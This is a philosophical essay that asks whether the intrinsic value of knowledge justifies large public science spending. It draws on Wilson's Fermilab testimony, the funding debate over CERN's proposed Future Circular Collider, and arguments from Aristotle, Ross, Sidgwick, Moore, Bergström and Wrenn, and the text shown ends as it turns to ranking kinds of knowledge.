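# The intrinsic value of knowledge as a justification for large scientific spending

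## The claim that discovery is worth paying for in itself

Governments spend large sums on basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular application in view. Particle colliders and space telescopes are among the most expensive examples. Their defenders usually point to benefits such as new technology and trained engineers. Some also argue that finding out how the world works deserves public money even if nothing useful comes of it. This argument rests on what philosophers call the intrinsic value of knowledge. People who accept that knowledge has this value still disagree about how much taxpayers' money it can justify spending.

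The physicist Robert Wilson made the best-known statement of the case in April 1969, while asking the US Congress to pay for the first accelerator at the laboratory in Batavia, Illinois, that became Fermilab. Wilson was the laboratory's first director and a veteran of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The federal government had funded physicists generously for two decades after the war. By 1969, according to Scientific American's *Protons and Pistols*, many members of Congress could not see how a big, expensive machine would serve the national interest as the bomb had.

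At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island asked whether the accelerator had any bearing on national security. Wilson answered that it had nothing to do with the military, and Pastore asked whether it would at least help the country compete with the Russians. According to Fermilab's *Some Words of Wilson*, Wilson replied that it would, but "only from a long-range point of view, of a developing technology". Otherwise, he said, the question was "Are we good painters, good sculptors, great poets?" He said the new knowledge had everything to do with honour and country but nothing directly to do with defending the country, "except to make it worth defending".

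According to Fermilab's *This Month in Physics History* (2018), the laboratory might never have existed if Wilson and a few colleagues had not won Congress over. It dates the hearing to 17 April, while the laboratory's collection of quotations gives 16 April. Senator Pastore supported the laboratory, according to WIST, a website of quotations, so he may have meant his question more as an invitation than an attack.

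Wilson mentioned a long-range technological benefit, but his answer did not rest on it. A country spends on defence in order to protect something, and the things it protects cannot all be further means of defence. Wilson put physics among them, beside painting and poetry. If he was right, the senator's question had the relationship roughly backwards, because defence exists partly to protect pursuits like physics.

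Wilson's answer referred to honour and to what "we" venerate, which suggests that he valued being a country that makes discoveries. This is slightly different from claiming that the truth about protons is worth having whoever discovers it, and the difference matters if a rival country offers to do the experiment. He also didn't address price, and poets cost far less than particle physics. A committee could agree with everything he said and still ask why it should spend this much, and why on physics.

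### Value and choice

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to, and final value is the value it has as an end in itself. A bus ticket bought to get to a concert has instrumental value, which it loses if the band cancels. Hearing the music has final value. The same thing can have both, as when a music student enjoys the concert and also learns from it. Some philosophers reserve the word "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's own nature, but most writers on science funding use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, and the distinction rarely matters for questions about funding.

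Knowledge often has instrumental value, but the dispute is about whether it also has value apart from its uses. A list of spin-offs, however long, is therefore no evidence that knowledge is valuable in itself. The World Wide Web began in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and that is a respectable reason for having funded CERN. It has no bearing on whether knowing about the Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's physicists discovered in 2012, is good in itself, since a person could consistently be grateful for the web and indifferent to the boson.

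Another, more damaging mistake is to confuse a question about value, whether knowledge is good as an end, with a question about choice, whether the right choice is always the one with the best outcome. Answering either question leaves the other open. Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare, or on some versions the most good, counted impartially. Utilitarians therefore agree about choice, but they do not all agree about what is good.

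Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, counted only pleasure and the absence of pain as good, so for him a discovery matters because of the happiness it brings or the suffering it prevents. Hastings Rashdall, the Oxford philosopher who named ideal utilitarianism in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), agreed that we should maximise the good but counted knowledge and virtue as goods alongside pleasure. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), also held knowledge to be good in itself. But he denied that we ought always to produce the most good, since he thought a promise can bind us even when breaking it would have slightly better results.

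Few people clearly defend the remaining combination, which rejects both claims. David Gauthier comes close in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that things have value only in relation to people's preferences, and that morality consists of the terms rational bargainers would accept, with no duty to maximise any total.

| | The right choice is always the one with the best outcome | The right choice is sometimes a different one |
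|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is good as an end | Rashdall | Ross |
| Knowledge is not good as an end | Bentham | Gauthier, roughly |

Utilitarians need not oppose colliders, though people who defend colliders by appeal to intrinsic value often take them for opponents. Rashdall, a utilitarian, agrees that knowledge is valuable in itself, but his followers must back whatever produces the most good overall, which might be a hospital. Ross, who was not a utilitarian, could grant that a collider would have the best results and still object if paying for it meant breaking a promise to, say, pensioners. A follower of Bentham could support a collider if it improved people's welfare enough. Economists look for such benefits in cost-benefit studies of colliders, and they can do this without assuming that knowledge has any final value.

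### The argument in four premises

Wilson gave Congress a reason to value the accelerator's results, which is some way short of a reason to pay for the accelerator. Getting from the one to the other takes at least four premises:

1. Some knowledge is good in itself.
2. This project would probably yield a significant amount of it.
3. That good is worth more than what the money would otherwise do.
4. The state may tax people to pay for it.

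Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that the state may fund the project and has good reason to. Anyone who rejects even one needs a different argument, and there may well be one. For example, a collider could still be worth funding as an investment in technology.

The claim that some knowledge is good in itself is modest. It is compatible with some truths being worth nothing, and it doesn't specify how much the others are worth. A person can sincerely accept it and still think that discovering a new particle is worth very little money.

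Physicists can partly assess the premise about yield, because they can say what a machine would measure. But whether a discovery is "significant" here is a judgement about worth, and a physicist's expertise does not obviously extend to that. The argument also implicitly compares funding the machine with not funding it. If another laboratory would make the same discovery five years later, the argument should count only the value of having the knowledge five years sooner.

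The argument depends most on the premise that compares the project with other uses of the money. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. Advocates of big science tend to move too quickly past this comparison, from the claim that knowledge is priceless to the conclusion that we should build the collider. But if knowledge is good in itself, so is the knowledge that a hundred smaller experiments would produce, and most people would say the same of health, so pricelessness doesn't help us choose between them. The comparison also requires that we can rank such different goods, at least roughly. Someone who agrees with Ross would want to reword the premise, because on that view producing more good is only one reason among several. The project's defender would have to show that the reasons for it outweigh all the reasons against it, including any that come from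 promises and fairness.

A project's value doesn't settle whether a government may tax people to fund it. A project could be the best possible use of a billion euros and still be something people should pay for voluntarily, which is how many believers think about churches. Governments also regularly spend money unwisely while acting within their authority.

### The Future Circular Collider

The largest current case is CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC). CERN operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at nearly the speed of light. Physicists there discovered the Higgs boson, which is central to explaining how other elementary particles get their mass. The discovery completed the Standard Model, the theory that describes the known particles and every fundamental force except gravity. After an upgrade, the LHC should run until about 2041.

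The FCC would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, in a new 90.7-kilometre tunnel under the Geneva region and neighbouring parts of France, at an average depth of 200 metres. CERN's *Projet du futur collisionneur circulaire* (2026), a summary prepared for public consultation, sets out the scientific aims. Physicists would use a very large number of collisions at a range of energies to measure the Higgs boson, the Z and W bosons and the top quark far more precisely than is now possible. They would then look for small departures from the Standard Model's predictions.

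Physicists have reason to think that the Standard Model is incomplete. As CERN's *Future Circular Collider* explains, astronomers have strong evidence for dark matter, but nobody knows what it consists of. Nobody can explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter either, and the mass of neutrinos is another sign of a gap in the theory. The new collider's tunnel could later house a second machine, a proton collider reaching about seven times the LHC's energy, but CERN does not expect that before the 2070s, and its engineers are still at the research stage.

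The premise about yield is much safer for better measurements of the Higgs boson than for discoveries of new physics. If the machine works, physicists will know the Higgs boson's properties more exactly than they do now. But nobody can promise that they will learn what dark matter is, and CERN says only that the measurements would serve "to search for clues" to new physics. Every measurement might agree with the Standard Model. Defenders of the project who rely on the value of knowledge need to say whether that outcome, too, would be worth the price.

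CERN puts the construction cost at about €16.2 billion over some 15 years, roughly a third of it for civil engineering for the tunnel. A reduced version, with two experimental caverns instead of four, would save around 15 per cent, or €2.4 billion. Lilienthal (2024), in *Current view to FC @ CERN*, a presentation on behalf of the German research ministry, put the cost of running the machine at more than €1.4 billion a year and pointed out that the estimates at the time left out the experiments.

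Most of the money would come from taxpayers in CERN's 25 member states. Their contributions for 2026 come to about €1.33 billion, converted from Swiss francs at the rate in CERN's consultation summary. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of this, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6, or about 58 per cent in total. Fabiola Gianotti, while director-general of CERN, said that the existing budget could cover 65 per cent of the construction cost. According to Scientific American, that left a gap equivalent to more than €5.4 billion.

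CERN's provisional plan is for contributions to rise by 1.5 per cent a year for eight years. By the end they would be about 13 per cent higher, or some €170 million a year more, based on the 2026 level. At that rate, the extra money would take more than thirty years to fill Gianotti's gap. The plan also relies on states outside CERN, and the laboratory is looking into private investment. CERN says it does not yet know whether the plan is feasible.

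A group of private donors that includes the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund named after Eric and Wendy Schmidt has already pledged €860 million, about 5 per cent of the collider's cost. CERN says this is the first time that private donors have wished to join it in building a research instrument. Pete Worden, the foundation's chairman, gave a reason similar to Wilson's, calling the effort to understand the universe "the mission that unites humanity". The premise about taxation does not apply to these donors, since they are spending their own money. They need only believe that the knowledge is good, that the collider would produce it, and that they have no better use for the funds.

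CERN's member states have so far agreed on the goal but not on how to pay for it. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents them, adopted a new strategy in Budapest that names the FCC as the preferred successor to the LHC. The vote was unanimous, according to Canelli (2026), Switzerland's scientific delegate to the Council, in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*. The Council did not approve construction. In a statement republished by the Wigner Research Centre for Physics (2026), the delegates asked CERN's management for a feasible funding plan so that they could decide by 2028. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) described the science as settled that month but the funding as unresolved.

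Germany, the largest contributor, has been the most openly doubtful. In February 2024 its research ministry told the Council that the FCC "has to be considered as not affordable". Lilienthal, presenting that statement to physicists three months later, estimated the German share at €4 billion to €5 billion after allowing for uncertainties and risks, and cited constitutional limits on borrowing, climate policy and the NATO target for defence spending as competing claims on the budget. The most CERN could hope for from Germany was constant funding. The ministry has not clearly changed its position since, and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still reported German reservations in late October. But Germany joined the unanimous vote in May, which suggests that it objects to the cost rather than the physics. The ministry's objection concerns the one of the four premises that compares this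 spending with other uses of the money.

Britain, France and Italy backed the strategy in the same vote and, as far as is publicly known, have promised nothing for construction. The UK particle physics community (2025) reported strong support for the FCC, but its funder has little to spare. UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects* describes a core budget that stays flat from 2026 to 2030 and a 2.7 per cent cut over four years to particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. The German particle physics community also gives the FCC its highest priority, regardless of the ministry's view of the price. This support is good evidence that the FCC would answer questions physicists care about, but weak evidence that the answers are worth more than whatever the treasury would otherwise buy, because physicists are not neutral judges of that and have no special knowledge of the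 alternatives.

Among the smaller contributors, the Netherlands fully endorsed the May resolution (Nikhef, *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, 2026). Switzerland has gone further. Its parliament passed a law in 2024 that makes the federal government responsible for approving important CERN building projects on Swiss soil, according to E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026). France and Switzerland have a second say as host states, because CERN cannot dig without planning permission from both. The French public debate on the collider closed on 1 October 2026, and an official assessment is due in early December (Terra, *Haute-Savoie*, 2026).

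Mark Thomson, who now heads CERN, has been making the case to governments with a mixture of reasons. In an October 2026 interview summarised by WinFuture, he argued that Europe must not retreat from fundamental questions about the universe even when public budgets are tight. The interview also cited the prospect of better high-temperature superconductors, which are used in energy supply and medical equipment, and the web's origin at CERN. Wilson had declined to rely on practical benefits like these. A government that votes yes in 2028 may do so for the superconductors, so its vote would not show that it had accepted the argument from the value of knowledge.

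Chinese physicists have designed a similar machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, but it is missing from the country's financial plan for 2026 to 2030. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reported that they would like to join the European project instead, and that they will try again for their own collider if the FCC has not been approved by 2029. CERN warns that Europe would then lose its leadership in particle physics. That is a reason to build for anyone who cares about European standing, as Wilson cared about American honour. But someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself, no matter who finds it, has reason to ask how much €16.2 billion would add to what humanity will learn anyway.

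## Whether knowledge is good in itself

Wilson's case for the accelerator starts from the premise that some knowledge is good in itself. People who rely on this premise in funding debates seldom defend it. Philosophers have debated it since Aristotle, and some have concluded that it is false, or that it is true but makes hardly any difference.

The premise is that having knowledge is good in itself, which doesn't imply that every truth is good. Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, gives the example of absolute poverty. Vast numbers of people live in it, and nobody thinks that is good. But believing that they do might be good, as opposed to believing something false or having no idea.

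The premise is also compatible with there being knowledge that people would be better off without. Philosophers call a value "pro tanto" when it counts in favour of something but other considerations can outweigh it. *Epistemic Value*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who has a dislocated shoulder mended at a hospital but catches meningitis in the waiting room. The visit was bad for him overall, but mending the shoulder was still good. Anyone who thinks knowledge is good in itself can likewise say that learning how a film ends before seeing it is bad overall, even though the knowledge has some value.

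Writers also tend not to distinguish between true belief, knowledge and understanding. Knowledge is, roughly, true belief held for good reasons. Understanding is a grasp of how facts fit together, and a person can know that planets move in ellipses without understanding why. An objection to the value of true belief may not apply to the value of understanding.

### What people want to know

Aristotle opens the *Metaphysics* by saying that all human beings by nature desire to know. His evidence is the delight people take in their senses, above all in sight, even when they don't intend to do anything with what they see. He adds that people took up philosophy only after they had secured the necessities of life, so they can't have wanted it for its usefulness. He needs a further premise to show that knowledge is good as well as desired, and the *Nicomachean Ethics* supplies one: a creature lives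 well by doing well whatever is distinctive of its kind. For human beings that is reasoning, and Aristotle concludes that contemplating the truth is the best activity open to them.

Later philosophers developed this into perfectionism, the view that some activities and achievements make a life or a society better whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Aristotle's own version depends heavily on his idea that nature gives creatures their desires for a purpose. Biologists since Darwin have explained desires by what helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, which can produce a craving for sugar or revenge as easily as a love of truth. Aristotle's conclusion is also about the life of the person who contemplates, so it doesn't apply to a taxpayer who helps pay for a collider and never thinks about it again.

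The philosopher James Schwartz, who argues in *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* (2020) that knowledge is the best reason for going to space, keeps the appeal to what people value but drops the appeal to purposes in nature. Schwartz's main premises in *The Intrinsic Value of Scientific Knowledge and Understanding* are that people value true belief for its own sake, and that their valuing it helps to explain the scientific worldview as a whole. Schwartz concludes that true belief, and therefore knowledge, is intrinsically valuable. This approach is naturalistic, meaning that it tries to fit value into the world as science describes it, without relying on a special moral sense to detect it.

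Schwartz was replying to Lars Bergström, a Swedish philosopher who doubts that anybody wants knowledge as such. Bergström (1994) argues in *Notes on the Value of Science* that people instead want to know the answer to some particular question themselves, and that a scientist typically wants to be the one who finds it. Most people are indifferent to most answers, and his examples are the use of adverbs in Shakespeare's plays and the causes of inflation in Yugoslavia between 1970 and 1975.

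He is probably right about the desires, but they are weaker evidence than he supposes. People mostly want particular pleasures for themselves, yet few of us conclude that pleasure is good only when it is our own. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought we want everybody to have some kinds of knowledge, such as an understanding of the physical and social world. Bergström answers that we want this only because it makes people's lives go better, and that the beliefs needn't even be true to do so, since Newton's mechanics would be good enough. But suppose parents could choose whether their children learned a true physics or a false one, and both would be equally useful and satisfying to the children. Most parents would choose the true one, and the benefits couldn't be their reason, since they are the same either way.

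Bergström's next objection is harder to answer. Even if people want knowledge for its own sake, it doesn't follow that knowledge is good. Some people want money, fame or power for their own sake, and we don't infer that these are good in themselves. He offers two other explanations of the desire to know. Curiosity may have helped our ancestors to survive, and people easily come to want something for its own sake when they have often wanted it as a means.

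If something is valuable in itself whenever people value it for its own sake, then money is valuable in itself, at least to misers. If being valued this way isn't enough, Schwartz has to identify something that truth has and money lacks. The fact that valuing truth helps explain science doesn't obviously set truth apart, because the love of money explains a great deal about economies. A historian explaining why people built telescopes has to assume that they cared about the truth, but the explanation works whether or not they were right to care.

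A naturalist can reply that there is nothing further to be right about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes subjective value, which depends on what people desire, from objective value, which doesn't. Schwartz's argument works if it is about subjective value, even in the case of misers. But then knowledge has value only to the extent that people are interested in it, and somebody who doesn't care about the top quark has no reason of this kind to pay for measuring it.

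Bergström also points out that the people who call knowledge intrinsically good are usually scientists and intellectuals, who have to justify their way of life to themselves and to whoever pays for it. This is a good reason not to judge the claim by how many of them accept it. If one physicist says that physics is worth having for its own sake, the agreement of a thousand others adds little. But the claim may still be true, just as health matters even though doctors have an interest in saying so.

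He adds that many cultures have not thought science important. They have had religion, music, gardening, story-telling or chess, and he sees no reason why science should be intrinsically better than any of them. If it isn't, only its results can justify giving it more money. A defender of the premise can accept this, as Wilson partly did by putting physics beside painting and poetry, but then the premise gives no reason to fund a laboratory over an orchestra.

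### Two worlds and a being that knows everything

W. D. Ross translated Aristotle's *Metaphysics* and *Nicomachean Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *William David Ross*), but his own argument that knowledge is good in itself doesn't mention desire. In *The Right and the Good* he asks the reader to compare two states of the universe that are equal in virtue, in pleasure, and in how far the pleasure goes to the virtuous. People in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than people in the other. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the first was better. If he was right, and if the two are equal in every other good, the difference in value must come from the understanding. He concluded that knowledge, like the other three, is good in itself.

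The comparison is only as reliable as the reader's ability to hold everything else equal. People who understand the universe usually enjoy understanding it, and they tend to end up with better medicine. Ross excludes these advantages, but they may still influence the reader's judgment. The example of parents choosing a physics for their children has the same problem.

His example also supports a narrower claim than that knowledge in general is valuable, because the better world has more understanding of general laws. Ross thought that isolated facts, such as the number of storeys in a building, were worth much less, though he held that it was still better to be right about them than wrong. The comparison also doesn't show how valuable understanding general laws is, since either an enormous good or a tiny one would make one of two otherwise equal worlds better.

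Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch defend the broader claim, that every true belief has some value. Wrenn quotes the central passages of both. Kvanvig's version runs as follows:

1. Imagine beings with no unmet needs and no limits on what they can take in, so that learning costs them nothing.
2. The cognitive ideal for such beings would include omniscience, which is knowledge of all truths.
3. If omniscience is part of the ideal, every truth contributes something to it, however trivial.
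4. So every true belief has some value of its own.

Lynch likewise holds that if believing the truth required no sacrifice, it would be good to believe all and only what is true. On this view, even the number of blades of grass would be worth knowing, but we don't count them because our time is short and we have better things to do. Kvanvig thinks this view also explains why people pursue some truths that promise no benefit, as when they explore the universe just to find out what is there.

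It isn't clear that what is ideal for a believer is ideal in any other way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ernest Sosa compares assessing beliefs to assessing coffee. Coffee has its own standards of excellence, and many people care about meeting them, but coffee may not really be valuable at all. An omniscient being would likewise meet the standards for belief perfectly, but the argument still has to show that meeting them is valuable.

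Some philosophers also don't share the intuition. In *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*, Daniel Whiting can't see what would be good about believing the truth about the length and colour of every hair on his head, even for someone with plenty of room for more beliefs. He also objects to the reply that such truths are good but outweighed. Every belief uses some of a finite person's attention and memory, so on this account truth alone is never enough to make a belief worth having. He finds it hard to see how that differs from saying that truth is neutral.

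It does differ if small values can add up or tip a close decision. Whiting proposes that false beliefs are always bad but true ones are not always good. This would not help justify funding a collider, because people can avoid false beliefs about dark matter more easily by having no opinion about it.

The distinction between being outweighed and being worthless deals with Bergström's most vivid example. Ivan has a few weeks to live and can do nothing except watch television. He can choose between rather good films, which he prefers, and educational programmes, which would give him somewhat less pleasure but much more knowledge. Bergström argues that if knowledge were intrinsically good, Ivan ought to watch the educational programmes, and his wife ought to persuade him if he refused. Bergström finds this absurd and concludes that neither knowledge nor the pursuit of it is intrinsically good.

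The absurdity follows only if the extra knowledge is worth more than the lost pleasure, which the premise does not imply. It also depends on a duty to choose whatever produces the most value, and Ross rejected that duty. The same reasoning would show that beauty is not good in itself, because a dying man may also watch a silly comedy instead of a masterpiece without doing wrong. Ivan's case does show that a few weeks of lectures are not valuable enough to make it wrong for him to give them up for a modest gain in pleasure.

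### Sidgwick and Moore

Henry Sidgwick made the classic utilitarian case against the premise that knowledge is good in itself in *The Methods of Ethics*, after fairly stating the view he rejected. He grants that a person may prefer grasping the truth to half-relying on generally accepted fictions, even if the truth is more painful and will bring no later benefit. This person wants a relation between the mind and the world, not a pleasant state of mind. Sidgwick's evidence is that we would think we had chosen wrongly if we later learned that our "truth" was false, even though that discovery couldn't change how pleasant the experience had been.

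Sidgwick admits that people have such preferences and asks whether they can defend them. He says that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Joseph Butler, we can justify the importance we give to truth only by its tendency to make sentient beings happy. He is reporting what he found on reflection. Ross reflected on much the same question and found the opposite, and a reader is free to side with either.

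He therefore turns to common opinion for a second argument. He observes that people are most impressed by knowledge that has proved fruitful. They also respect research that looks barren, but they know that it may unexpectedly prove useful and that curiosity is an innocent pleasure. When neither reason applies, they complain of wasted effort. He concludes that people honour science according to "a tolerably exact utilitarian scale", perhaps without realising it. When anyone seriously challenges a branch of science, as had recently happened with vivisection, both sides argue about the benefits and the suffering.

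The debate over the Future Circular Collider fits this description fairly well, with its talk of superconductors and the web. But people under attack tend to use the arguments most likely to persuade their opponents, so their arguments are weak evidence of what they value. Public admiration also doesn't track usefulness very closely. Einstein became world-famous in 1919, when astronomers reported that the sun bends starlight as he had predicted, and nobody could name a use for the finding. Sidgwick could answer that people enjoyed the news. But if he counts enough pleasures of this kind, his scale will fit anything people admire, and their admiration will no longer be evidence for it.

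Sidgwick's last argument has more force in budgeting than in philosophy. If truth, beauty and freedom are ultimate goods alongside happiness, we need a way to weigh them against one another. Sidgwick could not find or construct a systematic method that he thought deserved serious consideration. That would be a reason to wish there were only one ultimate good, but it is a weak reason to believe it, because nothing guarantees that everything that matters can be measured on one scale. Still, a finance minister can fairly ask how much knowledge is worth compared with other goods, and the claim that knowledge is good in itself doesn't answer that question.

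Sidgwick thought it rational to pursue truth for its own sake, "indirectly and secondarily", because people are happier when they care about things other than happiness. A physicist may therefore ignore usefulness in the laboratory, but the official who decides how many laboratories to build must consider it.

People who quote G. E. Moore, a student of Sidgwick's, in this debate often overstate or understate the value he gave knowledge. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore considered things in complete isolation and asked whether their existence would be good. He concluded that the best things we know are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and that no one can justify performing a public or private duty except for the sake of such things. He thought knowledge had "little or no value by itself", and he agreed with the utilitarians that most knowledge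 matters chiefly for its practical advantages.

G. E. Moore held that knowledge has little value alone but is an "absolutely essential constituent" of the highest goods. He explained this by appealing to what he called organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. To enjoy something beautiful, a person needs to perceive its beautiful qualities and feel an appropriate emotion. Neither is worth much without the other, but together they are worth a great deal. If the person also correctly believes that the beautiful thing is real, the whole is far better still, though that true belief would be worth almost nothing alone.

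Moore imagines a person who spends eternity contemplating lovely scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, but never discovers that all of it is an illusion. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the people existed. It would be worse partly because they are missing, but Moore argues that the falsity of the person's belief makes it worse still.

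Moore's principle of organic unities weakens one part of Sidgwick's case. Sidgwick had argued that an act of knowing is neutral when we separate it from the feeling that accompanies it and from its relation to the object. If Moore is right, a whole can be good even when each of its parts is neutral.

Moore's view helps the case for funding space telescopes. He says that knowledge about the constituents of a beautiful object can add greatly to the value of contemplating it, even when the same knowledge would have no value by itself. On this view, someone who looks at a photograph of a nebula and knows that stars are forming in it has a more valuable experience than someone who takes it for abstract art. But somebody has to look, feel something appropriate and be right about what they are looking at, so a measurement that nobody contemplates has none of this value. If two hundred specialists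 contemplate it, the value arises at most two hundred times, since some of them may feel nothing.

### Pointless truths

Wrenn challenges the claim that truth is good in itself by considering pointless truths, which nobody gains anything by believing, apart from whatever value there is in their being true. His examples include whether the number of blades of grass in his back yard is prime, and the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. If truth is good in itself, it should be good to believe even truths like these.

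He begins with a test. If truth were a greater good than something else we care about, there would be some amount of pain we ought to accept, or pleasure we ought to give up, for enough of it, and anyone who refused would be making a mistake. Other goods, such as beauty and pleasure, pass this test. A person who would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to preserve the *Mona Lisa* has misjudged the value of beauty, and someone who wouldn't accept a tiny loss of beauty for a very large gain in pleasure has misjudged the value of pleasure.

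Wrenn argues that truth fails a test of intrinsic value. If someone is offered a pointless truth in exchange for a ten-minute headache, they may accept, as some people would, but they would not be wrong to refuse. Wrenn thinks refusing would still not be a mistake if the offer were a thousand, a million or even a billion pointless truths. He applies the same test to omniscience by imagining a being that knows everything except the pointless truths. In his view, nobody would be wrong to choose that condition over complete omniscience with a headache, however short the headache was.

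Wrenn argues that we can easily compare truth with other goods when the stakes are high, which answers the possible objection that truth is a different kind of good and can't be measured against headaches. Given the choice between ending world hunger and learning the ratio of Smiths to Joneses, one should obviously end hunger. If a genie offered to tell him how many blades of grass are in his yard, in exchange for every trace of the *Mona Lisa*, he would lose far more than he gained. Because truth is worth less in every such comparison, he concludes that it is at best the least of the intrinsic goods.

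He then asks whether truth might outrank some other intellectual good. The most likely candidate is justification, or having good reasons for a belief. Suppose two oracles answer pointless questions. One is right 60 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, and the other is right 59.9 per cent of the time and explains herself convincingly. A person who prefers the second doesn't seem to be making a mistake, so truth doesn't reliably outrank justification either.

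Wrenn's final step is from the claim that truth is the least of the goods to the claim that it is not a good at all. If each true belief had even a little value, enough of them would be worth enduring a headache for. Since no number is enough, Wrenn infers that each belief adds no value. He presents this as the best explanation of our judgements about the headache, so it is open to challenge from other explanations.

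Many readers will say that they would refuse the billion truths too, but their refusal may not be evidence of how much the truths are worth, as Wrenn's argument requires. People may often decline to suffer for something good. Someone who won't accept a ten-minute headache to give a stranger eleven minutes of equally intense pleasure is only favouring themselves, not misjudging the value of pleasure. This reply has some force, but it weakens as the numbers rise. Refusing a headache that would give pleasure to a billion strangers looks like a mistake, while refusing one for a billion facts about grass still doesn't.

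The inference from "least" to "none" is easier to reject. Something can be good in itself even if no amount of it could outweigh some other good. Ross believed that pleasure is good in itself but that no amount of it could outweigh virtue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how he could hold both views. Similarly, truth might be good in itself even if no amount of it could outweigh any other good.

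Another possibility is that each additional true belief adds less value than the one before, so that the total never outweighs a headache. Wrenn sets this aside in a note, saying that an intrinsically good thing's goodness should depend on its own characteristics and not on how many others there are. That is a fair answer if "intrinsic" has its narrow sense, but it doesn't apply to final value, because a thing can be valuable as an end partly through its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake above an exact copy because she owned it.

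These replies show that truth as such may have some value, but not that the value is large. Wrenn calls what Kvanvig and Lynch have established "the merest quantum of value", since it appears only when nothing else is at stake. Something else is always at stake in a public budget, so a value this small would not change any spending decision.

Wrenn still has to explain the intuition that omniscience is better than anything short of it. He offers three explanations, none of which requires truth to be valuable. One is that people benefit from caring about truth for its own sake. Caring about it leads to useful discoveries, and psychologists have linked traits of this kind with greater satisfaction in life. Another is conditioning. People come to like a neutral thing when it regularly accompanies something they already like, which is why advertisers put pleasant images beside their products.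 True beliefs regularly accompany success, and people notice this especially readily because they tend to credit their successes to their competence and blame their failures on circumstances.

The third explanation comes from the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth. A chess player has to treat checkmate as a goal, and during the game it seems good in itself, though nobody thinks more checkmates make the universe better. Similarly, truth may seem worth having for its own sake to someone who reflects on their own beliefs, because aiming at truth is part of believing.

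Explaining why people hold a value doesn't refute it. Natural selection explains very well why we think pain is bad, and pain is still bad. Conditioning could also account for much of what people feel about beauty, friendship, or their country, so anyone who dismisses the value of truth on this ground will have trouble not dismissing those too. Wrenn claims only that if we would have had the intuition that truth is valuable whether or not it was, then having the intuition is poor evidence that it is. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the argument from omniscience, which rests on little except that intuition. Wrenn thinks caring about truth for its own sake may be good for us or even unavoidable, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop.

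### How much understanding could be worth

The discussion so far concerns true belief. Wrenn remarks that rationality, knowledge and understanding, if they are intrinsic goods at all, are unlikely to be lesser goods than truth, and he doesn't argue that they are worthless. His test can also be applied to understanding. Suppose that humanity would come to understand what dark matter is if you endured a ten-minute headache, but that no technology would follow and people would be no more or less happy. Somebody who refused would seem to be making a mistake, much like the person with the cake.

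Not everyone will agree, and Sidgwick would suspect that those who do are tacitly imagining the astronomers' delight. But the case is far easier to accept than the one about a billion blades of grass. Delight doesn't fully explain the difference, because we can imagine someone equally delighted by facts about grass. A simpler explanation is that understanding has a value that a mere collection of true beliefs lacks. This also fits Ross's two worlds, which differed in how well people understood the laws of nature.

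Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has value beyond that of true belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael DePaul argued that if only true belief had final value, any two sets with the same number of true beliefs would be equally valuable intellectually, and that they plainly aren't. His critics reply that the equality doesn't follow, or that nobody can say when two sets contain the same number of beliefs. Duncan Pritchard holds that understanding has a special value because it is an achievement.

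Schwartz rejects Pritchard's view, arguing that understanding contains nothing of intellectual value beyond the true beliefs that come with it. This is an awkward position for a defender of space science, because if understanding is worth only as much as those beliefs, Wrenn's argument applies to it directly and reduces the value of understanding the universe along with the value of counting grass. People who want to defend telescopes and colliders on intrinsic grounds therefore have good reason to hope that Schwartz's conclusion is correct but that the objection to Pritchard is mistaken.

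Even if understanding is valuable in itself, the arguments leave almost entirely open how valuable it is. It seems to be worth more than a headache, and hardly anybody would accept a famine for it. The price of a large project can seem close to either, depending on how it is described. CERN's member states have more than 500 million inhabitants, so building the Future Circular Collider would cost them about €2 a year each for fifteen years. That price seems closer to the headache, and refusing it may look like a failure to appreciate physics. But the total is €16.2 billion, which would save lives if it went to hospitals. Since our intuition reverses when the same sum is described differently, we can't rely on it to decide whether to spend the money.

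The objections do rule out arguing for a high figure by counting the truths a project would discover. A collider produces an enormous number of truths, most of them about individual collisions that no one will ever think about, and adding more of these doesn't strengthen the case. Neither do further decimal places in the mass of the Higgs boson, unless they change what somebody understands. So if every measurement agreed with the Standard Model, the intrinsic value of the results would depend on what that agreement helped people to understand, however precise the measurements were.

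## Which knowledge is worth the most

Defending an expensive project on intrinsic grounds requires both the claim that understanding is good in itself and some way of ranking the things people could come to know. If every truth were worth the same, the best research would be whatever found truths most cheaply. Someone paid €20 an hour to measure one grain of sand a minute would learn new truths for about 33 cents each, less than any cosmologist's would cost.

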